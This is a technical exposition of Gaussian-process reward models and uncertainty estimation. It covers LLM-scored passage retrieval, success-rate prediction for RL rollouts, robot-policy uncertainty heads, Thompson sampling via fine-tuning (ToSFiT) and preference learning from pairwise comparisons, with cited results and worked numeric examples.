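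An example with two labels, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1 shows the trade-off. One length scale is twice the distance between the two inputs, and the other is so short that their rewards are unrelated. If both labels are 1, they are 2.5 times as probable under the long scale as under the short one. If the labels are 1 and −1, they are 24 times less probable under the long scale. The fitted ℓ therefore tends to be longer when nearby inputs have similar labels than when their labels differ. The fit can be unreliable with few labels, so some developers use a rule of thumb instead, such as setting ℓ to the median distance between inputs.

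### An LLM's relevance scores for passages

A search engine ranks passages by relevance to a query. A large language model (LLM) can judge relevance well but is too expensive to run on every passage. In *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) have an LLM score a few dozen passages per query and use a Gaussian process to predict the scores of the rest.

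This retrieval task has the same structure as training a reward model on numeric scores. The query corresponds to the prompt, the passage to the response, and the LLM's score to the label. Retrieval is easier for two reasons. Each query gets its own Gaussian process, so the kernel only has to compare passages. The passages also already exist, and no language model is learning to write new ones that raise the score.

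The task is to recommend cities, hotels, restaurants or other places in response to a written query. The four datasets have 28 to 100 queries each and between 126,400 and 592,818 passages, such as reviews and descriptions. The LLM rates 25, 50 or 100 passages per query from 0 to 3, and the label is the average of the four possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities the LLM assigns them. The query is also a training point, with the highest possible score. The Gaussian process then predicts a score for every passage from its 384-dimensional embedding, and each place's score is the mean of its three highest passage scores.

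Standard dense retrieval ranks passages by the dot product of their embedding with the query's. This is a special case of Gaussian process scoring, because with a linear kernel and the query as the only labeled example, the predictive mean is that dot product times a constant. The score has a single peak, around the query. But a request for family-friendly cities might match passages about children's attractions, outdoor activities and hospitals, which lie in different parts of the embedding space. An RBF kernel can place a separate peak around each group.

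Liu and colleagues found that the RBF kernel beat the dot-product and cosine kernels on all four datasets, whether the labels came from GPT-4o or an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. On one dataset, they also started with 100 labels and added up to 20 more on highly relevant passages. The extra labels steadily improved the ranking under the RBF kernel but had almost no effect under the other two.

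The next table compares the RBF version with a baseline that uses the same GPT-4o scores directly and ranks only the passages the LLM has read. The numbers are NDCG for the top ten places, a measure of ranking quality that gives more weight to higher positions. A perfect ranking scores 100.

| Dataset | Dense retrieval | 25 labels: LLM alone / with GP | 50 labels: LLM alone / with GP | 100 labels: LLM alone / with GP |
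|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelDest | 36.6 | 30.9 / 40.1 | 37.1 / 44.5 | 40.6 / 47.2 |
| POINTREC | 17.9 | 20.6 / 20.0 | 23.4 / 26.2 | 25.5 / 26.9 |
| Yelp Restaurant | 36.2 | 37.4 / 40.2 | 42.6 / 45.1 | 45.9 / 48.7 |
| TripAdvisor Hotel | 29.7 | 34.9 / 38.2 | 39.7 / 43.9 | 43.8 / 48.1 |

The Gaussian process performed better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and with 50 labels it roughly matched or beat the LLM alone with 100. It added less than a tenth of a second per query, since the kernel matrix has only about 50 rows.

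The paper's headline gain of up to 65% is measured against a weak baseline. On TravelDest with 25 labels, NDCG for the top 30 rose from 21.9 with the LLM alone to 36.4. The LLM alone covered only 25 passages, too few to fill 30 places. Dense retrieval scored 33.2, so the gain over it is about 10%.

A follow-up on passage search, *Bayesian Active Learning with Gaussian Processes Guided by LLM Relevance Scoring* (Kim, Korikov and colleagues, 2026), reports exact figures for the kernels, again as NDCG for the top ten. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied 50 labels per query.

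| Collection | Passages | Dense retrieval | Linear | Matérn | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | 171,332 | 57.0 | 16.4 | 75.2 | 77.2 |
| NFCorpus | 3,633 | 31.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 38.4 |
| Robust04 | 528,155 | 39.1 | 25.5 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| TravelDest | 131,268 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 50.9 | 51.0 |

The RBF and Matérn kernels are nearly tied, so the exact shape of the decay hardly matters here. The linear kernel does far worse on the three large collections. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to relevant passages forming separate groups, which a linear function cannot represent. That cannot be the whole explanation, because dense retrieval is also linear but beat the linear kernel on all three.

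Extrapolation is a likely cause of the linear kernel's failure. A linear function fitted to 50 labels can give extreme scores to passages unlike any of the labeled ones, and a collection of 171,000 passages contains many that it scores wrongly. An RBF kernel's prediction falls back to the average on such passages. The linear kernel did nearly as well as the RBF kernel on NFCorpus, which has only 3,633 passages. If this explanation is right, the failure resembles overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

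### The value of the variance in passage search

Liu and colleagues rank by the predictive mean and never use the variance, so their results support the RBF kernel for predicting scores but don't test its uncertainty estimates. Kim and colleagues use the variance to choose which passages to label. After labeling the top 25 results of dense retrieval, they pick 25 more passages one at a time with an upper-confidence rule. This improved the final ranking by 0.6 to 3.3 points over labeling the next 25 results of dense retrieval. But the rule also uses the updated mean, which could account for the gain.

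*ReBOL* (Korikov and Sanner, 2026) compares choosing documents by the mean alone with choosing them by the mean plus one standard deviation. The system labels 100 documents per query in batches of ten. In the version that starts from several rewordings of the query, adding the standard deviation changed NDCG by between −1.4 and +0.6 points across five collections. It left the share of relevant documents in the top 100 unchanged on two collections and raised it by 0.9 to 2.8 points on the other three. In the version that starts from the original query alone, adding the standard deviation lowered that share on three collections.

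The settings may explain why the variance mattered so little. Korikov and Sanner use embeddings of length 1 and set both the length scale and the noise variance to 1. Suppose the 100 labeled documents are all unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0 to one another. The variance is then 0.65 for a new document unrelated to any of them and 0.39 for a labeled one. The standard deviations differ by only 0.18, on a relevance scale from 0 to 3. With a shorter length scale or less noise, the variance would differ much more between familiar and unfamiliar documents, though that might not improve the search.

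### Predicting a model's success rate

Similar prompts tend to be similarly hard, so during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a Gaussian process can predict how hard a prompt is from results on similar prompts. GRPO and similar methods get no training signal from a prompt on which the model always succeeds or always fails, because all its responses get the same reward. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the variance of a prompt's contribution to the update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Its method, VIP, divides a fixed budget of responses among the prompts to minimize the total variance, which gives more responses to prompts with p near one half.

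To do this, VIP has to estimate p before sampling. It sets p = logistic(g) and puts a Gaussian process on g, with an RBF kernel on 384-dimensional prompt embeddings and the median distance as the length scale. After each training step, it converts the observed success rates into values of g and updates its predictions for all the other prompts. It treats the observed rates as exact, which amounts to setting σ² = 0. This understates the uncertainty, since a rate estimated from eight responses can have a standard error of 0.18.

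A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLOO, a relative of GRPO, averaged 3.4% on 2024 AIME problems with equal allocation, 9.7% with VIP, and 7.0% when ridge regression replaced VIP's Gaussian process. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 18.3% to 30.6% with VIP and to 29.9% with ridge regression, so most of the benefit came from the allocation rule. Nguyen and colleagues credit the remaining difference to calibrated uncertainty, but VIP uses only the mean of g, and p(1 − p) measures aleatoric uncertainty. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that an RBF kernel on prompt embeddings predicts difficulty somewhat better than a linear model.

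### Kernel heads on a robot policy

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) test the variance directly in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, using SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They leave the trained model unchanged and attach heads that compute the Gaussian process variance from its internal embeddings, using an RBF kernel. Fitting a head requires only the embeddings of the training demonstrations. One head, KV-CTX, reduces a 2,888-entry embedding to 512 dimensions and rescales those dimensions to have equal spread. It sets the length scale so that the kernel equals 0.5 at a typical distance between neighboring demonstrations.

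The baselines were ensembles of two separately trained models. On ten simulated household tasks, the rank correlation between a task's average uncertainty and the robot's failure rate was 0.77 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for the best ensemble score. When new demonstrations for the training data were selected by uncertainty, the final success rate was 65.7% with KV-CTX and 61.9% and 64.4% with two ensemble scores, compared with 54.7% when they were selected at random. With only three training runs each, the gaps between KV-CTX and the ensembles are inconclusive. But KV-CTX needed far less GPU time, about one minute per round compared with 44 minutes for the ensembles.

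Simply counting the demonstrations for each task achieved some of this success, with a correlation of 0.82. Within a single task, KV-CTX gave a failed attempt a higher variance than a successful one only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. Keller and colleagues attributed this largely to randomness in the robot's execution, which made outcomes hard to predict.

One test with deliberately altered inputs paired a familiar scene with a familiar instruction from another task, which named objects missing from the scene. Heads that processed each input separately, before the model combined them, did not detect the mismatch. KV-CTX, which uses the combined embedding, ranked the altered input as less familiar than a normal one 93% of the time. For a reward model, this favors embedding the prompt and response together, or using a product kernel, over checking each separately.

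The combined embedding also made some errors hard to detect. When the robot's reported position was wrong by 3 centimeters, KV-CTX did no better than chance, while a head that used only the eight numbers describing the robot's state detected the error every time. Those numbers are a tiny part of the embedding's 2,888 entries, and the error hardly changed the embedding as a whole. A kernel on text embeddings could miss a wrong digit in a long calculation for the same reason.

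## A Gaussian process reward model used to train a language model

A language model in training keeps writing new texts that its reward model must score, whereas a search engine ranks existing passages. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian process as the reward model. Its method, ToSFiT, searches for the highest-scoring text for a single task, such as the best answer to one question, when each true score takes a lot of resources to obtain. During the search, ToSFiT updates the Gaussian process with the true scores and uses it to train the language model.

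### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is an alternative to upper-confidence rules. It draws one complete reward function at random from the posterior and selects the candidate that this function scores highest, so the chance of selecting a candidate equals the posterior probability that it is the best. It then observes the selected candidate's true score, updates the posterior and draws again.

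Suppose candidate A has a posterior mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the two rewards are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.41. B then has a 23% chance of being better, so Thompson sampling tries it 23% of the time. If B's standard deviation were only 0.1, Thompson sampling would try it less than 2% of the time.

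The standard deviation has to measure only epistemic uncertainty. If it included label noise, the method would keep trying B long after it had enough scores to estimate B's average accurately. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) links good estimates of epistemic uncertainty to a better balance between trying new options and using known ones.

With text, the difficulty is finding the candidate that the sampled function scores highest. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a protein 100 amino acids long has about 10^130 possible sequences, and discrete sequences have no gradient to follow. Calculating each candidate's probability of being the best is no easier. *LITE*, by Menet, Hübotter and colleagues, makes the computation for this almost proportional to the number of candidates, which is still infeasible with so many sequences.

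A language model assigns a probability to every text. ToSFiT trains the model so that this probability approximates the posterior probability that the text is the best. Sampling from the language model then replaces the search.

### The algorithm

1. The pretrained language model writes 16 texts in response to the task prompt, and a scoring function scores them. ToSFiT uses these scores to fit the prior mean and variance of the Gaussian process.
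2. The Gaussian process updates its posterior in closed form. It can now give a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for any text.
3. The language model writes 16 new texts. The Gaussian process evaluates all of them, and one gradient step makes the promising and the uncertain ones more probable.
4. The scoring function scores one of the 16, and ToSFiT refits the prior.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget of true scores runs out. ToSFiT returns the text with the highest true score.

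Each round thus costs one true score but gives the language model 16 training examples.

### An uncertainty bonus that depends on probability

The gradient step increases an objective that O'Donoghue and Lattimore proposed in 2021. It is the average, over texts x that the language model π writes, of

μ + √(−2 ln π) σ,

where π is the probability that the model writes x.

The square root comes from a property of the Gaussian distribution. If a reward has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its expected value given an event of probability p is at most μ + σ√(−2 ln p). For example, learning that the reward lies in the top 1% of its own distribution raises its expected value by 2.67σ, which is below the formula's limit of 3.03σ. If the event is that a particular text is the best, the formula limits that text's expected reward given that it is the best. Averaging these limits over all texts, weighted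 by each text's probability of being the best, gives an upper bound on the expected reward of the best text.

Because π appears inside the bonus, raising a text's probability also shrinks its bonus. Differentiating π(μ + √(−2 ln π) σ) with respect to π gives the effective reward

μ + (s − 1/s)σ, with s = √(−2 ln π).

ToSFiT standardizes this quantity within each batch, as GRPO does. The next table compares four invented texts.

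| Text | π | μ | σ | s − 1/s | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, well understood | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.82 |
| Common, uncertain | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| Rare, well understood | 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 4.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare, uncertain | 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 4.06 | 0.90 |

The rare, uncertain text has the highest effective reward, although its predicted reward is 0.10 below that of the first text. In a batch of these four, the average is 0.80, so the update raises the probability of the rare, uncertain text most. If that text then receives a mediocre true score, σ shrinks and the advantage disappears. Adding the uncertainty is reasonable here because a true score can correct an inflated estimate, which never happened in SearchLLM.

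Training reaches the optimum when every text has the same effective reward. For candidates A and B above, that happens when B has a probability of 36%, compared with 23% under exact Thompson sampling. The objective only approximates Thompson sampling, and in this case it leads to more exploration.

Almost every long text is rare in this sense. If each token has a probability of one half, s is 8.3 for a 50-token answer and 16.7 for a 200-token answer. So of two equally uncertain answers, the longer one gets the larger bonus, even if its content is ordinary.

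### Updates that do not slow down as data accumulate

The usual Gaussian process formulas need a matrix with one row for every observed score. ToSFiT avoids this by using a linear kernel, λ²φᵀφ′, where λ is the amplitude, or prior standard deviation, of the weights. This makes the Gaussian process equivalent to Bayesian linear regression. ToSFiT stores the d × d matrix

P = (ΦᵀΦ + ρ²I)⁻¹,

where ρ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by λ. The posterior covariance A⁻¹ is λ²ρ²P. The method also keeps two vectors, ΦᵀR and the sum of all embeddings, as well as the number of scores, their sum and the sum of their squares. A new score changes P by a Sherman-Morrison update and adds one term to each total. ToSFiT could then delete the individual text and score without affecting any later prediction.

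The same totals are enough to refit the prior mean and λ by marginal likelihood. With ρ fixed, both have exact formulas, which involve the inverse of the n × n matrix Σ = ΦΦᵀ + ρ²I only in products of the form aᵀΣ⁻¹b. Each product equals

[aᵀb − (Φᵀa)ᵀP(Φᵀb)]/ρ²,

where a and b are either the vector of scores or a vector of ones. Everything in this expression is already in storage, so each update takes time and memory of order d², whether there are ten earlier scores or a million.

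In the question-and-answer experiment, d is 257 and P has about 66,000 entries, while a kernel matrix for 1,000 scores would have a million. In the protein experiment, d is 1,281 and P has 1.6 million entries, so it would be smaller than the kernel matrix only in longer runs. Neither size matters much in practice. In a round that generated and scored 16 proteins, generation took 1.08 seconds, training the language model took 0.21 seconds, and the Gaussian process took a third of a millisecond.

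This shortcut requires a linear kernel on finite-length features. The RBF kernel, which did far better than the linear kernel in passage search, corresponds to an infinitely long feature vector, so it has no such matrix P.

### Enlarging the fitted prior

Fitting a Gaussian process by marginal likelihood can underestimate how much the reward varies. Suppose the first 16 answers are all alike and score between 0.76 and 0.78. The fitted amplitude will be small, and the Gaussian process will assign almost no probability to an answer scoring 0.9. The language model would then converge too early on the kind of answers it already writes.

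Menet and colleagues therefore multiply the fitted amplitude by 4, which multiplies the prior variance by 16. Because they hold the ratio ρ fixed at 0.01, the posterior means stay the same and every posterior standard deviation becomes four times as large. The objective becomes μ + 4√(−2 ln π) σ, where σ is the original standard deviation. They tried factors from 1 to 16 on a toy task and chose the one that best balanced exploration and exploitation. Since the factor was chosen to direct the search, the resulting standard deviations should not be read as calibrated error bars.

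### The regret bound

Regret is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward of the chosen text, summed over all rounds. Menet and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most the sum of two terms.

The first part grows with the square root of the product of T, the number of rounds, and the most information that T scores could provide about the reward function. For a linear kernel, this information grows only as d log T. So if the diversity of the language model's output stays about the same, the average regret per round falls toward zero, and going from 100 to 10,000 rounds cuts this part of the per-round bound to about a seventh. The previous bound for this objective assumed no relation between candidates and grew with the square root of their number. For proteins of length 100, that square root would be about 10^65.

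The second term adds up how far the language model falls short of the objective's maximum in each round. The theorem does not guarantee that this shortfall will shrink. If it stayed at 0.1, the bound would grow by at least 0.1 per round and could not show that the average regret falls toward zero. Menet and colleagues therefore start from a pretrained model with an informative prompt and take small training steps. Their experiments support both choices. Leaving the number of qubits out of the prompt made the results on quantum circuits much worse. On the question-and-answer task, a learning rate that was too high led to quick early gains and then stagnation.

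The proof assumes that the true reward is a random draw from the Gaussian process prior and that the noise is Gaussian with a known variance. In the experiments the reward is a fixed function and the prior comes from the data, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Related algorithms have guarantees for fixed functions, but only if the amplitude is large enough for the function's complexity, which is the theoretical reason for enlarging the amplitude. The bound also covers only the reward that the scoring function measures. If that function overrates padded answers, an algorithm with low regret will efficiently find padded answers.

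### Refining an answer about passwords

In the question-and-answer experiment, a language model, Qwen3 with 1.7 or 8 billion parameters, writes a help-page answer to "How do I reset my password?" The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of this answer and a hidden reference answer, which tells users to click a link on the login page, enter their email address and check their spam folder. The text-embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B produces both embeddings.

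The Gaussian process uses the same embedding model. Its features are the first 256 entries of the embedding of the prompt and answer together, scaled to length 1, plus a constant entry.

Menet and colleagues compare ToSFiT with seven baselines:

| Baseline | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Unguided generation | Samples from the pretrained model without feedback |
| Post-generation Thompson sampling | Chooses from a fixed pool of 1,000 generated texts |
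| Actor critic | Trains the language model on μ alone |
| Soft actor critic | Trains on μ plus a bonus for varied output, regardless of σ |
| Evolutionary search, by character | Splices and randomly edits texts |
| Evolutionary search, by LLM | Asks a language model to combine and change texts |
| FIBO | Shows a language model earlier texts with their scores and asks for a better one |

All methods that use a reward model use the same Gaussian process. Each method is measured by the best score it has found so far, tracked over roughly 1,000 evaluations and averaged over 25 random seeds. ToSFiT scored highest with both model sizes. The curves span only about 0.76 to 0.84 with the smaller model and 0.82 to 0.88 with the larger one, so the methods differ by a few hundredths of cosine similarity. It is unclear whether a reader would notice such a difference. With the larger model, FIBO had access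 to only the ten best earlier answers, because the full list would have taken too much memory.

The comparison with the two actor critics is the best evidence of what the variance contributes. The actor critic is essentially ToSFiT without the uncertainty term, whereas SearchLLM's experiments included no run without that term. The actor critic did worse than ToSFiT on all three tasks, and its output tended to lose diversity. The soft actor critic also did worse, even though Menet and colleagues reported the best of four settings for its diversity bonus on each task. Directing exploration toward uncertain texts therefore worked better than encouraging diversity in general.

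The task suits a linear kernel unusually well, though. With a fixed reference, cosine similarity is a linear function of the answer's normalized embedding, and the Gaussian process takes a large part of a closely related embedding as input. Human ratings of helpfulness would not have such a simple relationship to the features.

### Proteins and quantum circuits

The protein experiment used ProtGPT2, a 738-million-parameter language model for amino acid sequences, to search for proteins that remain stable when heated. The score was the negative of a standard instability index, which a program computes from the sequence without laboratory measurements. ToSFiT again found the best candidates. Scoring 16 proteins per round required fewer rounds but slightly more scores in total, which could be worthwhile when a laboratory can test many samples at once. Taking several training steps per score,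 up to eight, improved the results for a given number of scores.

In the third experiment, a coding model writes programs for six-qubit quantum circuits meant to prepare a low-energy state. ToSFiT outperformed the baselines here too. The features are measurable quantities of one or two qubits, and the energy is a weighted sum of nine measurable quantities, eight of which involve at most two qubits. The reward is therefore again almost linear in the features by design.

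### Differences from a general reward model

These experiments show that exact Bayesian updating is fast enough to use while training a language model, at least when the scores are numeric and the model is trained on one task at a time. A chatbot's reward model has to score answers to millions of different prompts, but each Gaussian process in the password experiment, as in passage search, covers only one prompt. A new prompt would need new scores and another round of training.

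The scores are also exact. With ρ = 0.01 and these features, one score reduces the standard deviation at the scored text from 1.41λ to 0.01λ. If the noise were as large as λ, as it might be with human ratings, one score would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.82λ. Collecting 1,000 human ratings for a single help-page answer would also take too much labor.

A fixed reward model in RLHF receives no new labels while the language model trains against it, so nothing would correct the errors encouraged by rewarding uncertainty. The reward model is also usually trained on choices, and the posterior then has no closed form, so running totals can no longer replace the individual comparisons.

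## Gaussian processes learned from pairwise comparisons: robot trajectories

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) showed how to fit a Gaussian process to choices between two items rather than to numeric scores. Roboticists later used the same approach to learn what people want a robot to do.

### Why the exact formula fails

Chu and Ghahramani assume that a person perceives the reward of each item with some Gaussian noise of variance σ² and picks the item that seems better. The difference between the two noise terms has variance 2σ², so

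P(a preferred to b) = F((r(a) − r(b))/(√2 σ)),

where F(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. This is the probit model. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, note that a different noise distribution, the Gumbel, leads to the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model instead. The two curves have almost the same shape.

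Let f be the vector of rewards of the n items in the data, and K their kernel matrix. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

−½ fᵀK⁻¹f + Σᵢ ln F(zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the reward of the chosen item in comparison i minus that of the rejected one, divided by √2 σ. The first term is quadratic but ln F(z), like the logarithm of the logistic function, is not. It is almost flat for large positive z and falls roughly like −z²/2 for large negative z. A comparison therefore rules out rewards that contradict the choice and leaves those that agree with it almost untouched, which makes the posterior lopsided.

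### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation takes two steps.

1. Find the peak f̂ of the log posterior. Chu and Ghahramani prove that finding it is a convex problem, so an optimizer cannot get stuck at a lower peak.
2. Replace the log posterior near f̂ with the quadratic −½(f − f̂)ᵀ(K⁻¹ + W)(f − f̂), where W is the curvature that the comparisons contribute. This is the log density of a Gaussian with mean f̂ and covariance (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹.

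Each comparison between a and b adds w to the diagonal entries of W for a and b and subtracts w from the two entries that link them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, w = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice at the peak. For a linear head, the same steps give a precision matrix, and each comparison adds p(1 − p) times the outer product of the embedding difference with itself.

For a new item with embedding φ, the approximation gives

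mean = kᵀK⁻¹f̂

variance = k(φ, φ) − kᵀ(I + WK)⁻¹Wk.

With numeric labels W would be I/σ², and the variance would reduce to the exact formula.

Suppose two responses have independent rewards with prior variance 1, so their difference has variance 2. Eight annotators compare them and split four to four. The posterior peaks at a difference of zero, where p = 0.5 and each choice has w = 0.25. The eight choices have the same effect as one numeric measurement of the difference with noise variance 1/(8 × 0.25) = 0.5. The variance of the difference falls from 2 to 1/(1/2 + 2) = 0.4.

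If all eight annotators prefer the same response, the peak moves to a difference of about 1.97 and each choice has w = 0.11. The variance of the difference falls only to 0.73, even though the model is now 99% sure which response is better. Unanimous votes show that the lead is large but not how large. The variance depends on the answers, so a developer can't calculate exactly how much a label will reduce it before collecting that label, as they could with numeric labels.

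The time for the main computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, not with the number of comparisons. In one of Chu and Ghahramani's tests, with 201 documents, going from 100 to 1,000 comparisons hardly changed the Gaussian process's running time, while the time for a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, grew faster than the square of the number of comparisons. They also turned five datasets with numeric targets into comparisons. The Gaussian process predicted held-out comparisons better than the SVM on all five, with statistically significant differences on three.

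### Errors of the approximation

The Laplace approximation is centered on the posterior's peak, which differs from the mean when the posterior is lopsided. For a single probit comparison with prior variance 2 for the difference in reward and noise variance 1, the exact posterior of the difference has mean 0.92 and variance 1.15. The Laplace approximation understates both, giving 0.77 and 1.06.

Larger examples show the same problem. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares the approximation with the exact posterior, a skewed version of a Gaussian process, after seven pairwise comparisons. The approximation heavily underestimated both the mean and the range of plausible values at one point.

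Expectation propagation, an alternative to the Laplace approximation, replaces each comparison's likelihood with a Gaussian factor and refines the factors one at a time. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, found that it had advantages over Laplace for binary classification, a closely related problem. Variational inference, another alternative, searches for the Gaussian closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Both methods still produce a symmetric distribution. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) found both expectation propagation and Laplace inaccurate in an example with 45 comparisons among 25 points. Sampling from the exact posterior avoids the problem but takes more computation. The Laplace approximation remains common because it is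 fast, and *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses it.

### Ranking arguments from online debates

Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, applied the method to text. Their data contain 1,052 arguments from online debates on 16 topics, with crowdworkers' judgments of which argument in a pair is more convincing. They represented each argument by the 300-dimensional average of its word embeddings and about 32,000 linguistic features, such as word counts and punctuation.

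To handle larger datasets, they use variational inference with 500 inducing points, which are inputs that represent the full set of arguments. The kernel matrix then has 500 rows however many arguments there are.

The table compares their method with an SVM and a neural network that reads the words in sequence. To produce rankings, these two learn scores that PageRank derives from the comparisons. The method in the last column derives the scores with the probit model and fits an SVM to them. Rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order of the arguments matches the reference order. Every method in the table uses both kinds of features.

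| Data and measure | SVM | Neural network | Gaussian process | Probit scores + SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned labels, accuracy on pairs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Cleaned labels, rank correlation | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Noisy labels, accuracy on pairs | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Noisy labels, rank correlation | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The Gaussian process ranks arguments far better than the first two methods, but the method in the last column ranks them nearly as well. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore comes from modeling the comparisons directly.

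The uncertainty did help with choosing which pairs to label. When each method repeatedly selected the pairs for which its predictions were most uncertain, the Gaussian process reached 70% accuracy with 100 labels, while the other two had not reached it with 400. But its probabilities were not always reliable. With word embeddings alone, the Gaussian process had 0.71 accuracy and an average log loss of 1.12. Predicting 50% every time would give a log loss of 0.69, so some of its wrong predictions must have been very confident.

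### The covariance between two comparisons

The difference between two jointly Gaussian rewards is also Gaussian, so a Gaussian process on rewards implies one on differences. Multiplying out the product of r(a) − r(b) and r(c) − r(d) and taking the covariance of each term gives

k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d).

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derive this formula and use it to treat preference learning as ordinary classification of pairs. Setting c = a and d = b gives the variance of a reward difference:

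k(a, a) + k(b, b) − 2k(a, b).

If a and b are nearly identical, the variance of the difference between their rewards is close to zero, and comparing them reveals almost nothing. Even if all rewards are independent with variance 1, comparing a with b provides information about how a compares with d. The two reward differences each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. Swapping the items in a pair gives a difference that has a correlation of −1 with the original, which ensures that the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to one.

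After training, the same formulas apply with posterior covariances in place of k.

### What comparisons can determine

Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves free, s(x), can be 5 for one prompt and −40 for the next. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that uncertainty about single scores is ill-posed, because even unlimited comparisons would not identify one reward function. Members of an ensemble could produce the same rankings but very different scores because each had learned different values of s(x). The paper therefore models the difference between two rewards directly.

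A prior makes the uncertainty about single scores well-defined, but comparisons can never remove part of it. In the example with eight annotators split four to four, the prior covariance of the two rewards is the identity matrix. With the diagonal as the variances of the two scores, the matrices are

K⁻¹ + W = [[3, −2], [−2, 3]] and (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]].

The variance of each reward falls only from 1 to 0.6, while the variance of their difference falls from 2 to 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. The comparisons carry no information about the sum of the two rewards, which keeps its prior variance of 2. Each reward is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, so its variance is (2 + 0.4)/4 = 0.6. Enough further comparisons would bring the variance of the difference close to zero but could not bring the variance of either reward below 0.5.

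This lower limit depends on the prior. If the two rewards had a prior correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for similar answers to the same prompt, the limit would be 0.95. The variance of a single score would barely decrease, however much the model learned about which answer is better.

The unidentified part also distorts penalties for uncertainty. Suppose s(x) has variance 0.95, and the remaining variance is 0.1 for one response and 0.9 for another. The identifiable parts have standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.95, a difference of 0.63. The full scores have standard deviations of 1.02 and 1.36, a difference of only 0.34. A rule that subtracts the standard deviation of each full score would therefore penalize the less certain response too little relative to the other.

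To rank responses to one prompt, a developer should therefore use the variance of a reward difference, for example between each candidate and a fixed reference response to that prompt. Training can also use reward differences. Xu and colleagues show that in RLOO, a response's advantage equals the average of its reward differences from the other responses in its group.

Absolute labels can supply the missing information. If someone also rated one of the two responses, with noise variance 0.5, the variance of that response's score would fall from 0.6 to 0.27.

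Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that predict a mean reward and a noise variance for each response. Comparisons also leave the scale of these models undetermined, because doubling every mean and every noise standard deviation changes no choice probability. Fang and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no labels, which record whether a response exceeds a low and a high quality threshold, identify both the mean and the variance. For example, if a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of −1 and a 50% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1, its mean is 1 and its noise standard deviation is 2.

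Their variance is aleatoric, so it can be large for a familiar response and small for an unfamiliar one. The anchor labels in their experiments come from other reward models or LLM judges, and any systematic error in those sources shifts the scores. A modest amount of absolute information can still fix the level and scale that comparisons alone cannot determine, and this result is useful for epistemic uncertainty.

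### Robot rewards from a few choices

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) learn a reward for robot trajectories from comparisons. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving. The robot shows a person two trajectories, and the person picks the better one.

A small set of numerical features describes each trajectory. In the Driver simulation, these are the distance to another car, the speed, the heading and the distance to the nearest lane center. Tosser, in which a robot knocks a falling capsule toward baskets, uses two features, and a task with a swimming robot uses ten.

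The model uses an RBF kernel, the probit likelihood and the Laplace approximation. To remove the free constant, Bıyık and colleagues set the reward to zero at an arbitrary reference point φ₀. Their kernel is

k(φ, φ′) − k(φ, φ₀)k(φ₀, φ′),

which is the covariance that an RBF Gaussian process has after one noiseless label at φ₀. One reference is enough because people can compare any two trajectories in the same environment. A language model's reward would need a reference for every prompt.

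The choice of reference changes the prior, so their claim that it involves no loss of generality is true only of the set of preferences that the model can represent. Before any comparisons, the difference in reward between the reference and a distant trajectory has variance 1 under the new kernel and 2 under the original.

### Choosing the next comparison

A person can answer only a few dozen questions, so Bıyık and colleagues choose the pair whose answer should provide the most information about the reward. They measure it as

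H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)].

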